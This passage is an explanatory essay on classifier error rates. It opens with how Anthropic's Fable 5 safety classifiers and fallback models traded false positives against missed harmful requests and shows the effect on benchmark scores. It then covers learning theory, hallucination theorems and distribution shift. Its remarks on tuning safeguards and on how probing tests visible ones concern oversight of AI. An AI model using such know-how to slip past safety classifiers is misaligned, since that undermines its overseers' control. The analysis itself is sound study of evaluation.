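The 5% is a trigger rate, the share of all sessions in which a classifier fired, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions in which one fired. The two rates are close if harmful use is rare. For example, suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifiers fire in exactly 5% of sessions, including every harmful one. They then fire in 4.9% of harmless sessions, and 98% of the sessions in which they fire are harmless. If every session consisted of 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a trigger rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests get through.

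An average over all sessions also hides large differences between users. Anthropic had set most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back, so a biologist could expect fallbacks on most work questions, while a novelist could expect hardly any.

The safeguards quickly drew criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, later told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the company's priorities. He argued that a less cautious release was not an option, so the realistic alternative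 to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time. He still wanted Anthropic to reduce the figure to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious. His argument is convincing for the average user but much less so for the biologist, who got Opus for most questions either way.

The harshest criticism that Goldman reports was of limits on AI development work that Anthropic applied without telling users. Anthropic made the limits visible within days, which also affected the error rates. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that it could target invisible safeguards narrowly, with very few false positives, whereas visible ones have to withstand probing. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

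On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a US export control order. It restored access on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are likely benign, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For the message filter, the equivalent would be a lower threshold.

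The first large reduction came on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly went to Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5.

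The same 85% fall in fallbacks could result from different changes in the error rates. For example, there might have been 100 fallbacks before the update, 10 of them on requests that the company still wants to block, and 15 fallbacks after it. If the new classifier catches the same 10 requests, the other 5 fallbacks are false positives, down 94% from 90. If it catches only 6 of the 10, there are 9 false positives and 4 new false negatives. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm), but it did not publish a false negative rate with the announcement.

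The meaning of "false positive" also shifts within Anthropic's August post. Anthropic first defines it as a trigger on content outside the classifier's scope, but later applies it to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which the company had chosen to block. At launch, when the scope was nearly all of biology, flagging a harmless question about viruses could be correct by the first definition and an error by the second.

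The next revision raised the same problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced an updated model on 1 September, describes the improvement in cybersecurity as 60% fewer false positives in one place and as around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. Part of the fall came from a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop. Allowing those requests reduces the number of flags even if the classifier is no better at telling the requests it should flag from the rest. A separate test would be needed to measure how much each edit contributed to the fall.

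Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is more informative because it measures the two kinds of error separately. The new classifiers got the highest possible score on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. They blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifiers did, though still more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two of the company's less capable models. Sonnet 5's classifiers blocked less defensive work but missed some of the harmful requests in a related test. The evidence has two weak points. A language model decided which sessions counted as purely defensive, and its mistakes would distort the block rate. And once classifiers catch everything in a test, the test can't show whether the revision has made them slightly more likely to miss harmful requests.

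There seems to have been a further change since. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic's first tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. The headline calls these blocks false positives.

### What the fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Independent testers of Fable 5 had to decide how to treat blocked questions. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered them automatically, but software that used the model directly received a refusal unless its developers had switched the fallback on. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 got 93.18% and second place when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but 55.56% and 94th place when every refusal counted as a failure.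 The classifiers therefore blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly in Fable 5's place. On Vals AI's overall index, where science questions like these are a small part, the choice made almost no difference (75.14% against 74.92%).

The trigger rate varied just as widely. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model does on its own, and nearly 100% on Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because a trigger rate depends on the mix of inputs and few customers work mainly on graduate-level biology.

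It is harder to work out how much the fallbacks reduce performance. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, but the diverted tasks may have been harder. The September release, Fable 5.1, allows a better comparison because Anthropic offers the same model to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Most of that gap is probably due to the safeguards, though some of it could be chance.

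### When both error rates can fall

If the scores are fixed, changing the threshold can't lower both error rates. If the scores already rank inputs by their likelihood ratio, no other way of using them can lower both either, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Lowering both requires better scores or additional information.

Adding a feature can help a lot. For example, the second score from the previous section reflects the sender's earlier messages. Summing the two scores cuts the false negative rate from 25% to 2.8% when the false positive rate is held at 1%. The engineers could instead lower the false positive rate somewhat and still miss fewer harmful messages than before.

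Anthropic's access programmes for vetted professionals work in a similar way. According to the August post, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner may ask about such a toxin in the same words, so it helps to know who is asking.

A second-stage check gives much of the benefit of an extra feature without computing it for every message. Suppose the platform with a million messages sets its first threshold at 1.5, which flags roughly 67,000 messages, and computes the second score only for those. If it keeps the flag only where the second score is above 2, it catches about 79 harmful messages with about 1,500 false positives, whereas the single threshold of 2.33 caught 75 with 9,900. The second stage can only remove flags, so compared with the first stage alone,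 it reduces false positives but adds some false negatives. Both error rates are still lower than with the single threshold because the second check allows a lower first threshold. Adding the two scores for all million messages would catch about 90 with the same number of false positives, but it requires the second score for every message.

The check has to bring in new information. Comparing the first score with a second, higher threshold is the same as using the higher threshold from the start. A human reviewer who sees only the text may notice things that the filter overlooked but, like the filter, lacks the surrounding conversation.

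More training data can also lower both rates if the classifier hasn't yet learned all its features allow. Suppose a filter trained on too few examples separates the centres of the two curves by 2.5 instead of 3. With a false positive rate of 1%, it misses 43% of harmful messages. More examples could bring that down to 25% at the same false positive rate, but no further if 3 is the largest separation the features allow.

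## Error that comes from limited training data

A learned classifier also makes mistakes on tasks with zero Bayes error, such as recognising prime numbers, because a limited set of examples does not determine how to classify other inputs. Its error rate depends on the number of examples, the range of rules it can learn, and whether its builders' assumptions suit the task.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

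Suppose a task has $2m$ equally common possible inputs, each with one right class. A learner, meaning any procedure that turns labelled examples into a classifier, gets $m$ correctly labelled examples. Nothing is known in advance about the classes, so every labelling is equally likely, as if a fair coin had been tossed for each input. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the learner's expected error is then at least 1/4.

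Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a very short proof. The $m$ examples cover at most half of the inputs, so a new input is one the learner hasn't seen with a probability of at least 1/2. The coin toss that fixed the class of an unseen input had no influence on the training examples. Whatever the learner answers, it is therefore wrong with probability 1/2. Even if it makes no mistakes on the inputs it has seen,

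$$\text{expected error} \ge \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{input is unseen}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{answer is wrong}} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

With 1,000 possible messages and 500 different ones in the training set, the learner can get those 500 right but will misclassify about 250 of the others. If the examples are drawn at random, some messages come up more than once, so 500 examples cover only about 394 different messages, and the expected error is about 30%.

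The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so a larger network or a cleverer training method can't bring the average error over all labellings below 1/4. A given learner may do much better on some labellings, but there is always at least one on which its expected error is at least 1/4. On that labelling, its error exceeds 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. If the probability were lower, the expected error would be below $\frac{1}{7} \times 1 + \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{4}$. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

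Sutherland (2025) points out in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that the difficult labelling depends on the learner and the number of examples. Another learner may handle it easily, and the same learner may succeed with more examples. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out only a learner that does well on every task.

### How the minimum error depends on the model class

Most learners choose from a limited set of rules, called the model class, so they can't produce every possible labelling. One example of a model class is all rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with zero. The usual measure of the size of a model class is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible labelling.

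A single threshold on a score has a VC dimension of 1. It can put any one message in either class, but it can't flag a message that scores 1 while letting through one that scores 2. Rosenblatt's Perceptron, with its 400 photosensors, has a VC dimension of 400. If 400 images each light up a different photosensor, the sign of a separate parameter decides the class of each image, so the machine can produce any labelling of them. This shows that its VC dimension is at least 400.

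The coin-toss argument also works on such a set of inputs. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and a learner that chooses from it gets at most $d/2$ examples, there is a task that some rule in the class solves perfectly but on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For the Perceptron, this applies to training sets of up to 200 images.

With more examples, the minimum error falls but doesn't disappear. Sutherland proves that for any learner and any $m > d/2$ there is a task, again one that some rule in the class solves perfectly, on which the error is larger than

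$$\frac{d-1}{32m}$$

with a probability of more than 1/100. In the task that proves it, one input is very common and $d-1$ others are so rare that the training set quite often contains fewer than half of them. The learner can only guess the classes of the ones it hasn't seen. For a VC dimension of 400 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.12%.

If no rule in the class is perfect, learning can be much slower. There is then a task on which, with probability at least 1/64, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at least $\sqrt{d/(320m)}$. With $d = 400$ and $m = 10{,}000$ as before, this is 1.1 percentage points. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many for the first bound. Choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set achieves both rates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, so the dependence on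 $d$ and $m$ is essentially right.

These bounds are for the worst task, though, and as Sutherland notes, a builder may learn little from them about the tasks that come up in practice. Large neural networks often have a VC dimension far larger than their number of training examples and still work well on photographs and text.

### The objection that real tasks are not arbitrary

By the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners are equally good on average over all possible labellings. But real-world labels aren't uniformly random. Messages with similar wording usually belong to the same class, and a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if one pixel changes. Sutherland makes this objection to people who conclude from the theorem that all learners are equally good. Experience shows that some model classes tend to work better than others.

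Sutherland objects in a similar way to a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who concluded from a theorem about computational difficulty that human-like AI is out of reach for the foreseeable future. As she restates it, the theorem shows that any fast learner fails on some tasks, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Other tasks, such as always answering "banana please", are easy to learn, and the theorem does not show which kind human-like behaviour is.

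The objection is right, but it also shows that a learner can generalize to unseen inputs only if it assumes that they resemble the seen ones in some particular way. Its errors are concentrated where this assumption fails. The rule that copies the label of the most similar training example works for many kinds of photographs, but it works badly for prime numbers when similarity is measured by distance. Every prime above 3 lies between two even numbers, so if the training set contains either neighbour but not the prime itself, the rule gets the prime wrong. Similarly, a message filter that relies on wording will classify most messages correctly, but many of its mistakes will be on threats in friendly words and jokes in violent ones.

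Some real tasks also have a part that is as arbitrary as coin tosses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. Birthdays are essentially random, so no algorithm could predict them for pets that weren't in the training set, even if it had trained on millions of photographs, which would be enough to learn to tell cats from dogs.

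### Approximation error and estimation error

A classifier's error above the Bayes error has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes error} + \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}.$$

The approximation error is the gap between the Bayes error and the error of the best rule in the model class. The estimation error is the gap between the error of that best rule and the error of the rule the learner chose from its limited examples.

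Suppose a vaccine is usable only if its storage temperature was between 2 and 8 °C, and a classifier has to learn this from labelled examples spread evenly between 0 and 20 °C. The Bayes error is zero. One learner uses a single cut-off and accepts everything up to the warmest usable example. The best rule of this kind has its cut-off at 8 °C and still wrongly accepts the 10% of vials that were below 2 °C, so its approximation error is 10%. A second learner accepts the range from the coldest usable example to the warmest. Its model class contains the correct rule, so its approximation error is zero. The expected errors are as follows:

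| Training examples | Cut-off: approximation + estimation | Range: approximation + estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% + 13% = 23% | 0% + 24% = 24% |
| 100 | 10% + 1% = 11% | 0% + 2% = 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% + 0.1% = 10.1% | 0% + 0.2% = 0.2% |

With five examples, the cut-off is slightly better because it has only one boundary to find, even though it can never be right. With 100 examples, the range is far better. More data reduces the estimation error of both learners but not the cut-off's approximation error.

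People who build real classifiers face the same choice without knowing either figure. A richer model class usually lowers the approximation error but needs more examples to keep the estimation error down. Training can also fail to find the best rule for the examples, which adds error that neither a richer class nor more data is sure to remove.

### Cases seen once and cases never seen

Even a large training set can contain very few examples of many cases. Builders can estimate how much they have missed by using a method that originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953. Suppose each of ten messages contains one slang insult. One insult occurs four times, another twice, and four others once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next message contains a new insult is the share of messages whose insult occurs exactly once, here 4 out of 10.

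This works as long as all messages come independently from the same distribution, because any of the ten could then just as well have come last. Four of them contain an insult that occurs nowhere else in the sample, so if any of those four had come last, its insult would have been new. The same reasoning gives the probability that the next insult has occurred exactly once so far. Two of the ten messages contain an insult that occurs twice in the sample, so if either had come last, its insult would have occurred once before, and the estimate is 20%.

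The estimate is reliable for large samples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derive the following guarantee from earlier work by McAllester and others. With a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the share of $N$ examples that occur exactly once differs from the true probability of something new by at most

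$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

At 95% certainty this is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 0.5 points for a million.

A classifier can be right about a case that wasn't in its training data. Nearly every message of more than a few words is unique, so if builders counted whole messages, the estimated share of new cases would be close to 100%. Filters still work because new messages share words and phrases with old ones. The estimate is more useful when builders count things that a classifier can't infer from others, such as the meaning of a newly coined insult.

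Many kinds of cases that are each rare can together make up a substantial share of inputs, a pattern called a long tail. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman used this pattern to explain why large neural networks do well although they fit even very odd training examples perfectly. Statisticians had long regarded such a fit as a fault, since an odd example may have a wrong label. If an odd example is the only one of its kind in the training set, however, the learner can't tell whether it is a mistake or the sole representative of a rare kind. A learner that ignores all such examples will misclassify later inputs of the same rare kinds.

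Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this on images later that year. They identified the training examples that a network usually got right only if it had trained on them, and found that removing these lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random examples. Zheng and Jiang reported the same pattern for three language tasks in 2022. The experiments support Feldman's claim that memorising some examples helps with later inputs, but they don't show that memorising every example does, and networks also memorise wrong labels.

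### From generating text to classifying statements

Language models produce text instead of choosing between fixed classes, but their false statements can also come from limited training data. Plausible false statements are often called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connected them to facts that occur only once in the training data. A 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), extended this result using a comparison with classification. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

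The theorem is about base models, which have gone through pretraining but no further training. Pretraining fits a model to a large collection of text by lowering the cross-entropy loss. To generate only valid text, a model has to give very little probability to invalid text, so its probabilities can also serve to classify texts as valid or invalid. If that classifier makes many mistakes, the model must generate many errors. In detail, the theorem uses the following quantities:

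- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of texts in each.
- $p$ is the distribution of the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors.
- $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the text $x$, and $\text{err}$ is the total probability that it generates a text from $\mathcal{E}$.
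- $\text{err}_{iiv}$ is the error rate on the classification task, which they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the texts in this task come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The classifier accepts a text as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above this threshold and how often such texts occur in $p$.

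The threshold is the likelihood ratio rule from the previous section, for two equally common classes, with the model's probability in place of the true one. The theorem then reads

$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The proof deals with false positives and false negatives separately. A false positive is an error that the classifier accepts. Each such error occurs in the classification task with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but because the classifier accepted it, the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{iiv}$.

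A false negative is a valid text that the classifier rejects because the model gives it too little probability. Let $b$ be the share of training text that falls below the threshold. Training text makes up half of the classification task, so false negatives add $b/2$ to $\text{err}_{iiv}$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model generates texts below the threshold with a probability of at least $b - \delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this probability, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The remaining probability, at least $b - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

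Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday but must always give a date when asked for it, and it assigns all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, just above the 1/365 that each date gets. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of its task. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $2 \times \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{364}$, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

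The bound is much weaker when there are few possible wrong answers. For a statement that is either true or false, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1 and the bound can't be above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model generated texts above the threshold more often than they occur in the training text, lowering all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss, and if it generated them too rarely, raising them would. Once training reaches a minimum of the loss, neither change can reduce it further, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

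### The birthdays that appear once

For arbitrary facts, the theorem gives an error bound based on the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how often it will have to produce a birthday that was not in its training data.

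The proof treats the right answers as random and independent of each other. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the answers to questions outside the training data might as well be drawn after training has finished, so the classifier does no better than chance on them. Let $\text{sr}$ be the singleton rate, the number of questions that training answers exactly once divided by the number $N$ of training examples. Then any learner satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

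$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for a million, but guarantees nothing for 10,000. The "at least 20%" therefore holds only in the limit of very large data sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most 20.1% for 100 million examples, so the bound can't be improved by much with that much data.

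The 20% must also be a share of training examples, not people. Suppose the data contains the birthdays of 100 people, 20 of them once and 80 of them 100 times each. The singleton rate is 20 out of 8,020, or 0.25%. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training data mentions them. Users may well ask more about obscure people, in which case the error rate could be considerably higher.

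According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments that Miao and Kearns published in 2026 largely confirm the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

Models can make errors even about facts that appear often in their training data. Kalai and Vempala noted in 2024 that their analysis gave no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, since these tend to appear many times in the data. Models were nonetheless notorious for inventing references. The *Nature* paper suggests that approximation error may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

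The preprint's clearest example of approximation error is the trigram model, which was common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time no matter how much text it is trained on. Counting letters may be a modern equivalent, because language models process text in chunks of several letters. The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right.

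### Abstaining, looking facts up and losing calibration

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, although several writers have concluded from results like these that they are inevitable in general. A system that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Its $\delta$ in the bound would be large, because it would abstain far more often than its training text does. Adding abstentions to the training text would not be enough to prevent hallucinations. The theorem on arbitrary facts already covers text that contains them, and a calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time.

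A model that abstains when it is unsure gives fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. In an experiment that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 4,326 short factual questions twice each and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. This is again a trade-off between two kinds of error, with the required confidence as the threshold. Most benchmarks count an abstention as a failure, so they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models in each question how the test penalises errors. For example, if a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

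A model that can look facts up doesn't need to have seen them in training. With a search engine, it can find a birthday that appears on a single web page, and studies cited in the preprint found that search reduces hallucinations. Search can't help if the birthday is not on the web, and the model must still guess or abstain. OpenAI therefore expects accuracy never to reach 100%, but considers hallucinations avoidable because a model can abstain.

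Training after pretraining can also worsen the calibration on which the bound depends. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and noticeably less so afterwards. A summary of a talk by the paper's co-author Vempala (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes this change to later training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. When $\delta$ is large, the bound no longer guarantees a minimum error rate, but the model may still make errors.

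Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that a model could not avoid hallucinations just by giving up calibration. They use the older 2024 framework, which has statements but no questions. In their analysis, hallucination depends on the probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. The framework assumes that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that generates unseen statements will almost certainly generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. One of the 2024 bounds became weaker as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the size of the training set.

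This result is compatible with the reply about abstaining, since a model that says only "I don't know" or repeats its training data has no innovation. The result's weak point is its assumption about unseen statements, which fits birthdays but not arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can state the sum of two numbers that never occurred together in its training data and be right nearly every time. The 2024 paper's predictions don't cover such systematic facts.

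Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, attribute hallucination to the training objective rather than to limited data. They argue that even a perfect learner with unlimited data can hallucinate when a question has several good answers. If the good answers are 2 and 10, equally often, the single answer with the lowest average squared error is 6, which nobody would accept. They state that their results also hold for the cross-entropy loss. But, as they acknowledge, that loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution. A model that did so and sampled its answers from that distribution would output 2 half the time, 10 half the time and never 6. Their argument is therefore more convincing for systems that output a single best estimate than for language models that sample their answers.

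## What a measured error rate says about new inputs

A classifier's error rate on a test set estimates its average error rate on new inputs from the same distribution. It doesn't show which of those inputs the classifier will get wrong, and the classifier may make errors far more often on inputs from a different distribution.

### The precision of a test result

Suppose the message filter gets 20 of 1,000 test messages wrong, a measured error rate of 2%. Another sample of 1,000 messages would probably give a slightly different figure. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to express this uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1% for the true error rate. If the true rate were 1.2%, about one sample in 40 would contain 20 or more errors, and if it were 3.1%, about one in 40 would contain 20 or fewer.

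Even a test without any errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no errors in $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A test with no errors on 1,000 messages is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors per million messages. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the engineers would need to test about three million messages and find no errors.

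The uncertainty is much larger for a rare class. With a base rate of 1%, a test set of 4,000 messages contains only about 40 harmful ones. If the filter misses 6 of them, the measured false negative rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 30%.

These calculations assume that the test examples are independent samples from the distribution the filter will meet in use. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Even then, it certifies only the average. A filter that fails on 2% of messages of every kind has the same error rate as one that misjudges every message in a dialect that makes up 2% of traffic and no other messages. The engineers can measure the error rate on the dialect separately if they think of it and collect enough examples, but they can't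 do this for a single message that nobody has sent before.

### Distribution shift

Suppose the people who write harmful messages adopt new spellings, and the centre of the harmful scores moves from 3 to 2. With a threshold of 2, the filter now misses half of the harmful messages instead of 16%. But because harmful messages are rare, the overall error rate only rises from 2.4% to 2.8%, and the number of flags per 100,000 messages falls from 3,093 to 2,752. Engineers who monitor only these two figures might not notice the problem.

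The error rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and "the classifier is wrong" is one such event. If the distance is 0.3 and the error rate is 2% on the old data, it could be as high as 32% on the new data. For the new spellings, the distance is only 0.0038 and the overall error rate rises by slightly less than that, but the false negative rate triples. In practice, the builders don't know the distance either.

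Changes that people hardly notice can have large effects. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an image classifier on photographs with strong random noise. It was right 57% of the time when they added the noise directly, but only 10% of the time on the published versions of the noisy images, which had been compressed as JPEGs. For one photograph, the classifier's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". Newer models trained on much larger image collections still have the problem to some extent. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur resembling frosted glass reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%.

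The text that detectors of AI writing must classify changes whenever a new language model comes out. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors on the output of one language model and tested them on the output of another. The detectors worked better when the two models' texts were hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.755 in one set of models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's writing overlaps with Qwen's and Llama 3.3's, and detectors trained on one of these models did comparatively well on the others.

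Accuracy can also fall because the new data contains a larger share of hard examples. If a filter is right on 99% of easy messages and 80% of hard ones, its accuracy drops from 98% to 94% when the share of hard messages grows from 5% to 25%. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) sorted images into groups by how much they confused a set of networks, measured the accuracy in each group on the old data, and reweighted the groups to match the new data. This explained a large part of the drop in accuracy. The method doesn't cover cases where a feature that used to indicate the right class stops doing so.

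### Equal test scores and different behaviour elsewhere

Suppose every threat in the training and test data is in capital letters, and no harmless message is. One filter may learn to recognise threatening words and another to recognise capitals. Both would get the same test score, but only the first would catch a threat in lower case. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on the test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argued that underspecification is a major reason why classifiers perform worse than expected in use.

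They distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favours the wrong rule. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis, so a network that used it would do better on a test set of similar pictures, and any well-trained network would tend to learn to use it. With underspecification, the right and wrong rules do equally well on the test set, and arbitrary details of training can decide which one the classifier learns.

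In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings and different seeds. They then tested them on artificially altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 |
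| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The 50 networks differed far more on some altered images than on ordinary ones, and small differences in their ordinary accuracy hardly predicted which would do better on the altered images. Pixelation lowered their accuracy by 56 points on average, much more than the networks differed from one another. In this experiment, underspecification explains why equally good networks differed on the altered images, but most of the loss was common to all 50. Networks first trained on a far larger collection lost less accuracy but still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

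In a medical experiment closer to real use, the team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more from network to network on these pictures than on the standard test set. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample was unlikely to explain all of the extra variation. In language tasks, networks that resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy differed considerably in how much they relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation.

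### Where accuracy carries over to new data

Miller and colleagues found a much more regular pattern. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, on old and new data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. (They stretched the scales near 0% and 100%, where differences in accuracy otherwise look small.) In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains:

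| Task | What differs in the new data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | new photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 0.996 |
| Land use in satellite images | later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs, pretrained models | cameras in other places | 0.881 |
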